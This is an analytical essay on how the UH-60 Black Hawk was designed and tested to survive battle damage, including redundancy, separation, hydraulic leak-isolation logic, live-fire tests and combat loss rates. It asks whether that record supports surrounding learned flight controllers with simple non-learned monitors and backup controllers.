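# Redundancy in the UH-60 Black Hawk as a precedent for non-learned safety layers around AI controllers

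## The aircraft, the controller and the argument from precedent

The UH-60 Black Hawk is a twin-engine helicopter that Sikorsky Aircraft builds for the US Army. It carries eleven equipped soldiers and a crew of three, and the Army routinely uses it to take troops into combat, deliver their supplies and evacuate the wounded. The Army chose the design in 1976 to replace the Bell UH-1, the single-engine "Huey" of the Vietnam War. Sikorsky still makes the Black Hawk, and delivered the 5,000th helicopter in the family in January 2023, according to Sikorsky Archives News' *Sikorsky Takes the UTTAS Prize* (2024).

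The Army wanted the Black Hawk to be an aircraft that one bullet or one failed part would not bring down. Its engineers assumed that some parts would break, so they asked for a backup for many vital functions. The same idea is appealing for machines with a different weak point, a controller trained on data rather than written line by line. If nobody can prove such a controller safe, perhaps engineers can surround it with simple, conventional protection and rely on that. Whether the helicopter's record supports this idea depends on what the Army did and why, and on what "protection" means in each case.

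### Why the Army wanted a tougher helicopter

Texas Tech University's *Vietnam* reports that the United States used nearly 12,000 helicopters in Vietnam, including over 7,000 Hueys. Hostile fire destroyed 2,249 Army helicopters, more than half of them Hueys, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Huey*.

In July 1962 a team of analysts went to Vietnam to find out how armour could best protect helicopter crews. The visit grew into a programme that collected reports on aircraft damaged by ground fire until the end of 1970. *Survey of Analyses of Combat Data for U.S. Army Aircraft in Southeast Asia* (Lindenmuth, 1974) reviews the results. The large majority of the incidents involved 7.62 mm bullets. Some aircraft went down after a single bullet struck a critical part, while others survived barrages of small projectiles or even a direct hit from a rocket-propelled grenade. The location of the damage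 could matter more than the amount. On one type of helicopter, a bullet through the oil cooler drained the oil, and the pilot had to shut down almost at once before the bearings seized, which always led to a forced landing. The engine and transmission held enough oil to keep the helicopter flying if something had closed off the leak.

Analysts use *susceptibility* for how likely an aircraft is to be hit and *vulnerability* for how likely it is to be lost once hit. Spare engines and duplicate controls reduce vulnerability but not susceptibility.

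The UH-60 came out of the Army's Utility Tactical Transport Aircraft System (UTTAS) programme. *The Decision to Develop the UTTAS* (Patnode, 1972), an Army War College case study, dates the programme to 1965, when the Army began looking for a successor to the Huey and approved a formal objective that October. The collection of damage reports continued for another five years, so the Army was seeking a successor before much of the evidence about how Hueys were going down was available. The war then slowed the project, and in January 1966 the Army extended Huey production to meet immediate demand.

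Studies continued for the rest of the decade, starting with 59 candidate aircraft on paper. One group inside the Army preferred an improved Huey, and Bell kept offering designs for one. The Air Force questioned whether it was wise to start on a new helicopter while helicopter vulnerability was, in its view, so unclear. The Army decided on a new aircraft on 10 February 1971, and Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard approved the decision on 22 June.

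Sikorsky received the request for proposals in January 1972. That August the Army hired Sikorsky and Boeing Vertol to build competing prototypes. It flew them against each other in 1976 and gave Sikorsky the production contract on 23 December. Keller (1977) reported on the trials to Congress for its audit agency, the General Accounting Office, in *Status of the Utility Tactical Transport Aircraft System Program*. In the last 200 hours, the old Huey averaged 6.29 hours between failures and Sikorsky's prototypes averaged 2.97. Keller thought the figures might not be valid, and the Army expected the new aircraft to improve as it matured. The figures measure how often parts fail, not whether the aircraft survives when one does.

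Toughness was only one of several aims. Two Army engineers, Ronald Gormont and Robert Wolfe, listed the priorities in order in AGARD's *Rotorcraft Design* (1978), the proceedings of a NATO symposium. Performance came first, then maintainability and reliability, then the ability to travel inside a transport aircraft, and vulnerability fourth. Lindenmuth also acknowledges that the combat data had limited influence. Some requirements for the new generation of aircraft came from specific lessons, but others arose simply because the war had made people more willing to listen, and analysts had so far worked through only 22 percent of the reported Huey incidents.

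Still, the lessons did reach the specification, which drew on reports on damaged Hueys and required gearboxes that could run for 30 minutes without oil. *Timely Win of the Black Hawk Helicopter*, Leoni and Linden's account from inside Sikorsky, quotes a former company president who believed that Vietnam had taught the Army exactly what it wanted.

### Controllers, written and learned

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. An autopilot, for example, takes in the aircraft's height, speed and tilt many times a second and sends commands that position the control surfaces.

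In a written controller, engineers choose the rules. A very simple rule might be to raise the nose by one degree for every ten metres below the chosen height. Anyone can read that rule, work out its effect when the aircraft is 30 metres too low, and find the line to change if the answer is wrong. A learned controller has no such line, because its designers pick only a general form, often a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure alters the numbers until the outputs score well on recorded flights or in simulation. Engineers can print out all the finished numbers and still not be able to tell what the controller will do in a situation that the training left out. Adaptive controllers add a further difficulty because they keep changing in service.

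A *protective layer* is a separate, non-learned mechanism that can block, correct or replace the learned controller's commands. Suppose a learned controller flies a small unmanned aircraft that must never go below 100 metres. The layer's *monitor* checks height and rate of descent and determines when to intervene. Its *backup controller*, which is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, then levels the wings and pulls up.

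The monitor cannot wait until the aircraft reaches 100 metres, because a descending aircraft needs room to stop. Say it is sinking at speed *v*, the backup takes a time *t* to have any effect, and it then produces a steady upward acceleration *a*. The height lost before the descent stops is

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Suppose the backup has to keep the aircraft above a floor of 100 metres. With a delay of half a second and an upward acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, an aircraft descending at 20 metres per second loses 50 metres before it stops descending, so the monitor has to act at 150 metres. At 40 metres per second the aircraft loses 180 metres, so the monitor has to act at 280. The *recoverable set* is all the combinations of height and descent rate from which the backup can still keep the aircraft above the floor, and the monitor must hand over to the backup before the aircraft leaves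 that set.

Engineers call this arrangement *run-time assurance*. They don't have to prove beforehand that the learned controller is safe, but they do have to justify the monitor, the backup, and their assumed values for *t* and *a*. If the real aircraft pulls up more weakly than they assumed, it will descend below 100 metres even if the layer works as designed.

### Redundancy, and how it fails

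*Redundancy* means having more than one way to perform a function, and duplicate parts don't guarantee it. Lindenmuth treats a second engine as an asset only if either engine alone can keep the helicopter flying. Otherwise, the second engine is a liability, because there are two engines to hit and losing either brings the helicopter down. Human backups also have limits. The Vietnam records include helicopters that crashed after enemy fire wounded or killed the pilot during a critical manoeuvre, even though a second pilot had his own controls.

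*Separation* means placing redundant parts so that one event cannot damage them all. If two hydraulic lines run side by side behind the same panel, a bullet that hits one is likely to hit the other. The damage reports include cases in which a single round struck components of several systems, and Lindenmuth wanted these cases analyzed further, partly to learn how to space duplicate parts.

Two altimeters with the same software error will give the same wrong reading, however far apart they are installed. This is an example of a *systematic fault*, an error of design or specification that is present in every copy and appears whenever the triggering conditions arise. The defence is *diversity*, building the redundant parts differently so that they do not share the same faults. For example, if a radar altimeter is paired with one that works from air pressure, a wrong pressure setting affects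 only the second reading.

A *common-cause failure* occurs when a single cause, such as a bullet, a fire or a software bug, makes several redundant parts fail. The unmanned aircraft above is vulnerable to one if its controller and monitor rely on the same altimeter. If that altimeter reads 60 metres too high, the controller will fly the aircraft too low and the monitor will not detect the error.

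Safety engineers often use the *component-failure model*, which treats accidents as the result of parts that fail at random with known probabilities. If two hydraulic systems each fail on one flight in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight once in a million flights. A shared cause that disables both once in a hundred thousand flights would make double failures about eleven times as common and account for ten out of every eleven.

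Battle damage fits the model well enough. As Lindenmuth points out, a bearing is starved of oil in the same way whether a bullet cut the oil line or a fitting failed. It is less clear where a controller belongs in the model when all its parts work but its command is wrong.

### The argument and its premises

The argument from precedent is roughly that the Army could not buy a helicopter whose parts never failed, so it asked for redundant protection around the vital functions and lost fewer aircraft as a result. By the same reasoning, nobody can yet guarantee that a learned controller never errs, so engineers should put independent protection around it and can expect a similar benefit. This conclusion follows only if four things are true.

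1. Designers can list the dangerous events in advance.
2. Redundant protection reduced losses.
3. The protections failed independently enough.
4. A learned controller resembles a damageable component in the respects that matter.

Later accidents show which events the designers left out of their specifications. The Army based its list of events on years of recorded hits. A loss from a cause not on the list counts against the premise, and so does an accident in which every part worked as intended. Even a good list is specific to the circumstances it was written for. Lindenmuth describes Vietnam as mostly a low-intensity war, while most of the analytical studies of the time assumed a heavier threat. The aircraft that must stay above 100 metres is an easy case because the list has only one event and an instrument measures it. A rule such as "Never fly in a way that startles people on the ground"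 would be much harder to specify.

The evidence on whether redundancy reduced losses comes from firing tests, records of aircraft that took hits, and loss rates (aircraft lost per 100,000 flight hours). But the UH-60 differed from the Huey in many ways, which makes the effect of redundancy hard to isolate. For example, it had more power in reserve, which could account for much of any improvement in the loss rate. The AGARD paper cites a sample of Army accidents in Vietnam in 1966, nearly half of which were attributed to marginal performance or inadequate control.

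A cleaner comparison includes only aircraft hit in the same system and counts how many crashed with and without a duplicate of that system. Army analysts did this for hydraulics, comparing four helicopters that had dual systems with an aircraft that had a single one, but the detailed numbers are in a classified companion volume. Lindenmuth says that measuring the value of any single improvement was the most frustrating part of the work, because no official system consistently recorded when a given feature had saved an aircraft.

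Showing that two protections are independent takes drawings, damage reports, and tests in which a single event could disable both. The survey had already found that some systems on existing helicopters were not really redundant under a wide range of conditions. With a learned controller, engineers have to look for shared sensors, power supplies and computers, and also for shared assumptions, which are harder to spot. If a team trains the controller and tunes the monitor in the same simulator, both inherit the simulator's errors about the world. The premise requires only "enough" independence, since no two parts of one aircraft are wholly independent, and how much is enough depends on the loss rate that the design has to reach.

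Helicopter data cannot show how closely a learned controller resembles a damageable part. That takes experiments on learned controllers and reports of their failures. A severed oil line is a definite event, but a controller can fail with nothing broken, in a situation that its training left out. The monitor's designers may have left out the same situation. A hydraulic pump also works the same way whether or not a second pump stands by, whereas a controller trained with its safety layer switched on might rely on that layer, for instance by descending too fast and leaving the backup to pull up. In that case, engineers could not use a failure rate measured with the layer off to estimate how often the backup has to act.

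## How the UH-60 was made to survive a single hit

The Army required its new helicopter to be capable of at least 30 more minutes of safe flight after one hit, anywhere on the aircraft, from a 7.62 mm armour-piercing incendiary bullet. Engineers could check this requirement part by part. Such a bullet has a hard core that gets through metal and a compound that flashes on impact, so it can break a part or set fire to leaking fuel. *Study on Rotorcraft Safety and Survivability* (Couch and Lindell, 2010) traces the requirement to losses in Vietnam, where many helicopters had one engine, few duplicate systems and fuel tanks that could not withstand a crash.

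The requirement covers one bullet, not a second bullet, a cannon shell or a rocket-propelled grenade. Half an hour is usually enough to get away from whoever fired, since a helicopter flying at 120 knots covers 60 nautical miles in that time. The length of the flight also determines which damage counts as fatal. Collins and McAulay (2005), in *Vulnerability Reduction Techniques for Battlefield Helicopters*, give the fuel tank as an example. One bullet is unlikely to starve the engines straight away, so an analyst who cares only about the next few minutes can treat the tank as fairly safe. If the helicopter has to fly for longer than the tank takes to drain, the tank is highly vulnerable. The same applies to a gearbox that is losing oil.

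According to Lindenmuth, bidders had to submit a vulnerability assessment with their designs, and the winner had to keep assessing changes as the design developed, with tests on material samples, mock-ups and worn-out parts. A change made on the drawing board often cost little or nothing, while a retrofit was usually difficult and expensive.

### Vulnerable area

Analysts turn a requirement like this into a quantity called *vulnerable area*. They list the critical components, meaning those whose loss would bring the aircraft down, and then the ways in which a bullet could disable each one. A bullet can sever a control rod, for instance, or tear it so that the ragged edge catches on the structure next to it. From any given direction, each component has a *presented area*, the size of its silhouette. The analyst multiplies each presented area *A* by the probability *p* that a hit there is fatal,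 and adds up the results:

vulnerable area = *A*₁*p*₁ + *A*₂*p*₂ + *A*₃*p*₃ + …

Dividing the total by the silhouette of the whole aircraft gives the probability that one random hit from that direction brings it down.

The simple sum works only for components without a spare. For the rest, analysts need to know which parts a single bullet can pass through. Collins and McAulay describe computer programs that trace straight lines of fire through a model of 1,500 to 2,000 components. The programs then use a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations of failures are fatal, to determine what each shot does to the aircraft.

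A made-up example shows why the layout matters. Suppose a part has a silhouette of 0.2 m², and a bullet that hits it has a 50% chance of disabling it. The designer then adds an identical part.

| Arrangement | Area where a hit can be fatal | Chance that it is | Vulnerable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part, no spare | 0.2 m² | 0.5 | 0.1 m² |
| Two parts directly in line, either one is enough | 0.2 m² | 0.25 | 0.05 m² |
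| Two parts that overlap on 0.02 m², either one is enough | 0.02 m² | 0.25 | 0.005 m² |
| Two parts side by side, the aircraft needs both | 0.4 m² | 0.5 | 0.2 m² |
| Two parts directly in line, the aircraft needs both | 0.2 m² | 0.75 | 0.15 m² |

Adding the spare halves the vulnerable area. Moving it out of line cuts what remains by a factor of ten, so most of the gain comes from separation. (The example assumes that the bullet is as dangerous to the second part as to the first, and that the two outcomes are independent. A real bullet slows down and may start to tumble.)

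When the aircraft needs both parts, as in the last two rows, it is better to put them close together. Collins and McAulay recommend this for the rods that carry the pilot's different commands to the rotors. Losing any one of these rods would probably bring the helicopter down, so separating them doesn't help.

Both methods depend on the direction of fire, since two pipes that are well apart when seen from the side may be in line when seen from below. Collins and McAulay also warn that most duplication in helicopters is there for reliability, and that designers often put the two copies next to each other to make maintenance easier. Adjacent copies still protect against the failure of a worn-out pump, but give much less protection against a bullet.

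A low figure for one hit can also lead readers to underestimate the risk from several. Collins and McAulay estimate that a single small-arms hit brings down a small utility helicopter such as the Huey about 5 percent of the time, and that five hits do so roughly 20 percent of the time. This estimate treats every hit as equally dangerous. With redundant parts, later hits are more dangerous because a bullet that disables one part leaves the other without a spare. In the third row of the table, this raises the vulnerable area from 0.005 to 0.1 m², so an aircraft that has survived its first hit may be twenty times easier to bring down through that system.

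### Engines and fuel

The Black Hawk's two engines sit on the cabin roof with the main gearbox between them. A freewheel unit disconnects an engine that stops, so the other engine doesn't have to turn it.

Whether a helicopter can keep flying on one engine depends on its altitude, speed and weight. Lindenmuth describes a study of armoured rescue helicopters that had lost an engine in combat. Analysts compared how the aircraft performed with predictions based on those three factors, partly to find out how much the armour had reduced single-engine performance. Armour protects components, but enough of it can make the helicopter too heavy to fly on one engine.

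Nagata, Mittag and colleagues (1976) flew Sikorsky's prototype 162 times for *Government Competitive Test Utility Tactical Transport Aircraft System (UTTAS) Sikorsky YUH-60A Helicopter*. They found that it responded mildly to a sudden engine failure, but it missed its targets for single-engine take-off and single-engine top speed and met only two of the twelve performance commitments they checked, mainly because it was too heavy. The Army's development directorate replied in 1977 that the production aircraft would meet the specification.

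The second engine was a backup only under some conditions. According to the U.S. Army's *Operator's Manual for UH-60A Helicopter, UH-60L Helicopter, EH-60A Helicopter* (1996), crews may have to drop their external fuel tanks if an engine fails at high weight. A helicopter also needs more power to hover than to cruise, so an engine failure that is harmless at 100 knots can force a landing from a hover. In run-time assurance terms, the remaining engine has a recoverable set, and a heavily loaded helicopter can be outside it before anything has failed.

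Each engine normally draws fuel from its own tank by suction rather than relying on a pump in the tank. If a bullet cuts the line, the engine draws air and the flow stops, whereas a pump in the tank would keep pushing fuel into the airframe. The tanks seal themselves around a bullet hole, as do all the fuel lines except the one to the auxiliary power unit, a small extra turbine that drives a generator.

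Suction does not always deliver fuel to the engine. During the 1976 trials, one engine would not start because its feed line was empty. The fuel had probably drained back into the tank through a valve that had stuck open, and the testers eventually refilled the line by switching to the other tank. Collins and McAulay add that suction may work poorly in hot weather at high altitude, where fuel vaporizes more easily. The production aircraft therefore has an electric booster pump in each tank that the crew can turn on if fuel pressure falls, although using it brings back some of the danger from a cut line.

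A crossfeed lets either engine use either tank. Collins and McAulay point out that a single bullet through a crossfeed valve can cut off all the fuel. The Black Hawk has a selector valve for each engine, plus check valves that stop air in a failed engine's fuel line from reaching the working engine.

### Hydraulics and the leak that follows the backup

Hydraulic servos move the rotor blades at the pilot's command. Three pumps supply them, each with its own reservoir. The left side of the main gearbox drives the No. 1 pump, the right side drives No. 2, and an electric motor drives the backup.

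Each of the three main rotor servos has two stages that work together, one powered by the No. 1 hydraulic system and the other by No. 2. If a stage loses pressure, a bypass valve opens so that it does not lock the other. The pilot can turn off either stage, but an electrical interlock prevents this unless the other has at least 2,350 pounds per square inch. The tail rotor servo also has two stages but uses only one at a time. No. 1 normally powers the first stage, and the backup pump can power the second. No. 2 also runs the pilot-assist servos, which make the controls lighter and help to steady the aircraft.

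The U.S. Army describes the three hydraulic systems as completely independent, but a backup pump would still lose its own fluid if it fed a leaking line. The Black Hawk handles this with an automatic system that monitors fluid levels and pressures, closes valves and starts the backup pump. It responds to a leak in the No. 1 system as follows.

1. When the No. 1 reservoir runs low, the logic cuts off No. 1 from the tail rotor servo, starts the backup pump and switches the tail rotor to its second stage. If the level stops falling, the hole was in the tail rotor's branch.
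2. If the reservoir empties anyway, the backup pump takes over all of No. 1's work. If the backup's own fluid level then holds, the hole was upstream of the point where the backup joins the system.
3. If the backup reservoir also runs low, the hole must be in the main rotor servos' first stage. The logic does not close this one off. The pilot has to do it with a switch on the collective stick.

If the pilot does so, the helicopter loses one stage of the main rotor servos and keeps the backup pump. Otherwise, the leak also empties the backup reservoir and the tail rotor loses both of its servo stages, although No. 2 still powers the main rotor servos.

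A leak in the No. 2 hydraulic system sets off a similar sequence, which starts by shutting off the pilot-assist servos. Without them the pilot has to push harder on the pedals and the collective, but can still fly. In both cases the logic first shuts off something the aircraft can do without or has a backup for, and uses the result to locate the leak.

Lindenmuth describes an earlier, simpler safeguard. After bullets through oil coolers had forced down many helicopters, designers fitted other types with a sensor that detected sudden oil loss and a valve that cut off the cooler. The engine or transmission then ran hot, but it kept working long enough for the helicopter to reach a safe landing area.

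This part of the Black Hawk most resembles a monitor and a backup controller, and it shows that independent systems can become connected during an emergency. The backup reservoir is separate from No. 1 until the logic connects them. After that, a hole in the wrong place can drain both, and the last defence is for the pilot to notice a caution light and move the right switch.

The backup also takes time to act, as does the backup controller that has to pull up an unmanned aircraft. The backup pump delivers full pressure after about half a second when powered by a main generator, or four seconds when powered by the auxiliary one. The main rotor's other servo stage works throughout, but the tail rotor has only one active stage, so it has to wait for the pump.

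Some devices that protect equipment are dangerous in flight. On the ground, a thermal switch protects the backup pump from overheating. Once the helicopter takes off, a switch on the left landing gear disables the thermal switch and one of the automatic cut-outs on the generators. Presumably, the designers would rather let the pump burn out than have it shut down while the pilot needs it.

### From the cockpit to the rotors

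The two pilots sit side by side, each with a full set of controls. Collins and McAulay argue that seat armour adds less to the aircraft's survival than it might seem to, since from most directions one bullet cannot disable both pilots. They accept that the crew's lives may matter more than the helicopter. Vulnerable area measures only the loss of the aircraft, so armour that saves only a pilot does not reduce it.

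Separate linkages run from each pilot's controls to a point where they combine into a single path. That path leads to a mechanical mixing unit, which coordinates the commands (for example, it increases the tail rotor's pitch when the pilot commands more lift), and then to the servos. Collins and McAulay consider it impractical to duplicate a whole mechanical control run, so designers make the single run hard to break. According to Collins and McAulay, a control rod must be 40 mm in diameter to survive a hit from a tumbling 7.62 mm bullet. For the ends of the rods, Sikorsky developed a joint with three pivots instead of the usual single bolt, and any one of the three can fail without consequence. Because the pivots are within a few centimetres of each other, this redundancy may be enough for a bullet but not for an exploding shell.

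A thick rod has a smaller vulnerable area than a thin one, even though it is a bigger target, because the chance that a hit is fatal falls by a larger factor than the target grows.

The tail rotor controls, by contrast, use thin cables, which are hard to hit. On older helicopters with paired cables, such as the Soviet Mi-24, a hit almost always means losing control of the tail rotor. On the Black Hawk, the cables turn a spring-loaded lever called a quadrant. If a bullet cuts one cable, the springs keep the quadrant working normally and a caution light comes on.

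The repair lasts only until the crew shuts the helicopter down or it loses hydraulic power. The spring then overcomes the servo that was holding it and disconnects the other cable as well. Pilots therefore have to treat the helicopter as broken even if it seems to steer perfectly.

If both cables fail, another spring sets the tail rotor blades to the angle for balanced flight at cruise power, and the pilot can no longer adjust them. Lindenmuth reports that combat experience supported two ways to land a helicopter in this state. With enough forward speed, the pilot should make a running landing, touching down like an aeroplane. Otherwise, the pilot should go straight into autorotation, a descent in which the air keeps the main rotor turning.

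The designers also protected the pilot from faults in the automatic system that steadies the helicopter. The system has two channels, and with one switched off, the other can use only 5 percent of the control range. If one of the motors that hold the stick and pedals in position jams, the pilot can push through a slipping clutch. A malfunction in the second channel normally disconnects it and turns on a light, but a malfunction in the first may produce no warning except erratic motion, which the pilot has to recognize before turning the channel off. Nagata and colleagues found that the prototype could still return and land in simulated instrument conditions with the whole automatic system not working.

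### Electrical power

The backup hydraulic pump runs on electricity, so the hydraulic protection depends on the electrical supply. The helicopter has two main generators, and either can carry its whole electrical load. Each sits next to the main hydraulic pump with the same number, so one bullet could stop a pump and a generator together. The surviving generator can still run the backup pump. If the backup pump could draw only on the generator beside the pump it replaces, that bullet could disable both the main pump and its backup, even though the hydraulic and electrical systems would each look redundant on their own diagrams.

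The auxiliary power unit's generator can supply everything essential to flight. If both main generators have failed, it cannot also run the rotor blades' de-icing system, so the helicopter shuts that system off. Two converters supply direct current, and each can take over from the other.

The battery is a last resort after several failures. At 80 percent charge, the older nickel-cadmium type lasts about 22 minutes by day and 14 by night, and the newer lead-acid type lasts about 38 and 24. Only the lead-acid type lasts half an hour, and only by day. The half-hour requirement depends instead on a single bullet being unable to disable all the generators.

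### Gearboxes, shafts and blades

Both engines drive the main gearbox, which turns the main rotor, the shaft to the tail rotor, both main generators and both main hydraulic pumps. Much of the aircraft's redundancy therefore depends on one gearbox. But the rotor can also drive the gearbox, so the pumps and generators keep turning in autorotation even if both engines have stopped.

The gearbox has no spare, so the designers made it fail slowly. Oil lubricates the gears and bearings and carries away their heat. Without it they heat up and expand until they seize, and a run-dry design is meant to delay this long enough for the crew to land. The U.S. Army gives a figure of 30 minutes at cruise after losing all oil, both for the main gearbox and for the two smaller ones in the tail. Crews should not assume the same endurance in a hover or a climb. Collins and McAulay describe 20 minutes as the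 normal minimum for helicopters.

Most of the main gearbox's oil passages run inside the casing, where a bullet is less likely to reach them, though the lines to the oil cooler are external. Two oil pumps work in parallel. The switch that warns of low pressure is at the point farthest from the pumps. Magnetic plugs catch metal particles from worn gears, completing an electrical circuit. To avoid false alarms, the system burns off very small particles, and the sensor in the main gearbox's sump also waits 30 seconds before it turns on a warning light.

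Alternatively, a gearbox can use a lubricant that won't drain away. The AH-64 Apache, the Army's attack helicopter of the same generation, uses gearboxes lubricated with grease instead of oil.

Run-dry time is useful only if the crew knows about it. In Vietnam, pilots often landed as soon as they saw they were losing oil, even in enemy territory. Lindenmuth thought some of the aircraft lost this way could have flown on to somewhere safer, and he wanted the manuals to tell pilots how long they could fly after losing oil.

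Six lengths of aluminium tube carry power to the tail, and they can keep turning with a bullet hole in them. Collins and McAulay explain that manufacturers achieve this by making the shafts wide, at least 115 mm if they have to withstand a tumbling 12.7 mm bullet. They add that a helicopter can survive losing drive to its tail rotor if it is flying forward fast enough to stay straight. The greater danger is often that the broken shaft thrashes about and destroys the controls and hydraulic lines around it.

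Each main rotor blade has a titanium spar that carries the load, with fibreglass and honeycomb behind it. The spar is filled with pressurised nitrogen. If it cracks, the gas escapes and an indicator at the blade root turns red, which alerts the ground crew but not the pilot. In the tail rotor, the designers removed parts instead of protecting them. A flexible graphite-fibre beam runs from the tip of one blade to the tip of the opposite one, and its bending replaces lubricated bearings.

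### What each protection depends on

| How it protects | On the Black Hawk | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated | Engines, fuel supplies, hydraulic pumps, servo stages, generators, converters, pilots' controls | One event that reaches both copies, or conditions in which one copy is not enough |
| Hardened | Rotor blades, tail drive shaft, control-rod joints, self-sealing tanks and lines | A heavier weapon than the designers planned for |
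| Degrades slowly | Gearboxes without oil, tail rotor control after a cut cable, battery power | Time, or shutting down in the case of the cable |
| Protects only in a crash | Energy-absorbing landing gear, crashworthy tanks, breakaway fuel valves | A harder or different impact |

The crash protections are there to protect the people inside when the other measures fail and the helicopter comes down, as some will. They do not help it stay in the air for the 30 minutes of flight. The landing gear can absorb a descent of up to 39 feet per second (about 12 metres per second), and the breakaway valves close off the fuel lines if the airframe breaks up.

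The designers did not duplicate the main gearbox, the rotor mast, the hub, the mixing unit, the tail drive shaft or the tail gearboxes. The requirement to survive a hit "anywhere on the aircraft" covers all of these parts, and for them it depends entirely on how likely a hit is to be fatal. Engineers can check from drawings that two hydraulic lines take different routes, but they need live-fire tests to show that a gear will keep turning with a bullet in it.

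A safety layer around a learned controller also has parts without a spare. The monitor and backup controller may have their own computer and sensors, but they usually share the learned controller's actuators, so neither controller can move an actuator that jams.

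## What the test and combat records show

Since 1987, US law has required the armed forces to shoot at a major new or upgraded aircraft before building it at full rate. The target must be a complete aircraft equipped for combat, unless the Pentagon agrees that this would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The original Black Hawk was already in service by then, so the Army fired at it under a separate programme for existing equipment, from 1986 to 1994. Shortages of money and hardware left some questions unanswered.

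The UH-60M is a modernized Black Hawk with new rotor blades, engines and cockpit displays. In 1999 its test manager planned no live-fire tests because he saw it as only an upgrade. Army and Pentagon evaluators replied that an upgrade can change how well an aircraft survives a hit, and that the live-fire testing law applied. Rick Seymour and Vincent Volpe describe the resulting tests in a 2010 article for the magazine of the military's Joint Aircraft Survivability Program Office.

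### Shooting at a Black Hawk

The Navy was upgrading its own versions of the helicopter at the same time, so the Army and Navy divided the work. Between June 2001 and October 2006 they fired 144 shots, 40 of them at running machinery. The evaluators also used more than 400 earlier tests and reports of combat damage from Grenada, Turkey, Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan.

The testers chose ammunition that they did not expect to destroy the helicopter with every hit. It ranged from an ordinary 7.62 mm bullet, through armour-piercing incendiary rounds of 7.62, 12.7, 14.5 and 23 mm, to high-explosive incendiary shells of 23 and 30 mm. Most of these rounds are much heavier than the bullet in the Army's original requirement. The summary of the shots lists nothing larger than 23 mm, so the testers may never have fired the 30 mm shell.

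The tests began with shots at single components, most of them stationary, then moved to complete subsystems, such as the fuel system or the tail rotor, and then to a whole helicopter with its engines running. Each stage had fewer shots than the last because each shot cost more, and the engineers used the early results to decide where to aim the later ones. Starting early also gave them time to change weak parts before production.

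The whole-helicopter tests used a prototype of a Navy version on a floating stand that let it hover in place. Frederick Marsh and Anne Hackman describe the method in a 2004 article for the Joint Technical Coordinating Group on Aircraft Survivability. The stand rested on air bags, whose pressure showed when a damaged helicopter would have started to sink. To test the rods that set the angle of the main rotor blades, the testers used a hydraulic ram to apply a load while the bullet struck, then to push and pull on the damaged rod to imitate the flight home. To preserve the prototype, they shut it down once it vibrated enough that a pilot would have reacted, so those runs could not show how much longer the helicopter would have kept flying.

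### Results of the firing tests

Seymour and Volpe report that the UH-60M has low vulnerability to several weapons, including some heavier than the 7.62 mm armour-piercing bullet. They report that it may still be vulnerable to certain projectiles and high-velocity fragments, which they do not name.

In its 2007 report to Congress, *UH-60M Black Hawk Utility Helicopter*, the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation found that the UH-60M was no more vulnerable to the bullets and shells it was likely to face than its predecessor, the UH-60L. Combat data showed that a Black Hawk can survive some hits from rocket-propelled grenades but not most hits from shoulder-fired missiles. The two versions share most of their redundant systems, so comparing them cannot show how much redundancy reduces vulnerability.

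The tests also showed that a hit on the main gearbox could block the screen of the chip detector, the sensor that catches metal from damaged gears. One bullet might damage the gears and also interfere with the device meant to report the damage. DOT&E asked the Army to put another fire detector and extinguisher nozzle in the engine compartment, strengthen the structure there, and add fire protection around the fuel plumbing.

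DOT&E called the live-fire programme adequate although testers had not yet fired at the main rotor mast, which has no backup. They fired armour-piercing rounds at it in May 2008, but with no load on it, according to DOT&E's *UH-60M Black Hawk Upgrade Utility Helicopter*. A test like that measures the damage to the mast but does not show whether the mast could still hold up a helicopter.

Engineers had assumed that a new, more durable gearbox could run without oil because its design was similar to that of its predecessor, which could. Marsh and Hackman noted in 2004 that nobody had fired at the new gearbox. DOT&E's *Black Hawk UH-60M* records that tests were under way in 2005.

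Two later parts show why similarity to a tested part is weak evidence that a new one will survive as well. The Army planned a further upgrade with a composite tailcone instead of a metal one. DOT&E's *Black Hawk UH-60M Baseline and UH-60M Upgrade* reports that testers shot at it and found "significant ballistic vulnerability". A redesign missed its targets for weight, cost and survivability, and the Army went back to metal. New actuators for the main and tail rotors also failed to satisfy the testers and needed redesign. Each new part had the same job as the old one, but the old part's test results did not apply to it. Retraining a learned controller raises the same problem for any evidence engineers gathered beforehand.

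The upgrade would also have replaced the mechanical flight controls with computers. By September 2009 the Army had not finished the laboratory tests of how those computers would respond to battle damage. The software was already causing problems without any damage. Pilots in a simulator completed 16 of 21 missions, and software anomalies affected 14 of those 16 to some degree. The Army had proposed in August not to produce the upgraded version.

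According to the 2007 report, the radar warning receiver gave so many false alarms that crews eventually ignored its correct warnings too. Anyone designing a monitor has to worry about false alarms for the same reason, at least where a person can ignore the monitor or switch it off.

These records do not show how likely a hit is to bring down a Black Hawk. Engineers aimed the test shots where they had doubts, so the share the helicopter survived is not an estimate of its chance of surviving a random hit. The sample is also small. Even if the 40 shots at running machinery had been random and none had been fatal, the true chance of a fatal hit could be as high as about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

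### Combat losses in two wars

Combat gives larger numbers, but the loss rate is the product of susceptibility (the chance that a helicopter is hit) and vulnerability (the chance that it is lost if hit). The loss rate therefore falls if the enemy hits fewer helicopters, even if the helicopters are no tougher.

Couch and Lindell compared US helicopter losses to enemy action in Vietnam (2,066 over 12.7 million flight hours) with those in Iraq and Afghanistan between October 2001 and September 2009 (70 over 3.0 million). Smithsonian magazine's count of 2,249 for Vietnam would raise the Vietnam loss rate only slightly. Small arms and automatic weapons caused 94 percent of the combat losses in Vietnam and 31 percent in the later wars. The study gives no loss rates by weapon, so the second and third rows below are its overall rates multiplied by these percentages.

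| Combat losses per 100,000 flight hours | Vietnam | Iraq and Afghanistan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All helicopters, all weapons | 16.26 | 2.31 | 7 times lower |
| All helicopters, small arms and automatic weapons (calculated) | about 15.3 | about 0.7 | about 21 times lower |
| All helicopters, other weapons (calculated) | about 1.0 | about 1.6 | about 1.6 times higher |
| Cargo and utility helicopters, all weapons | 13.39 | 2.05 | 6.5 times lower |
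| Attack and observation helicopters, all weapons | 25.86 | 2.67 | 9.7 times lower |

The later loss rate for cargo and utility helicopters, the group that includes the Black Hawk, is based on only 35 losses. With so few losses, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.9, which is still far below 13.39.

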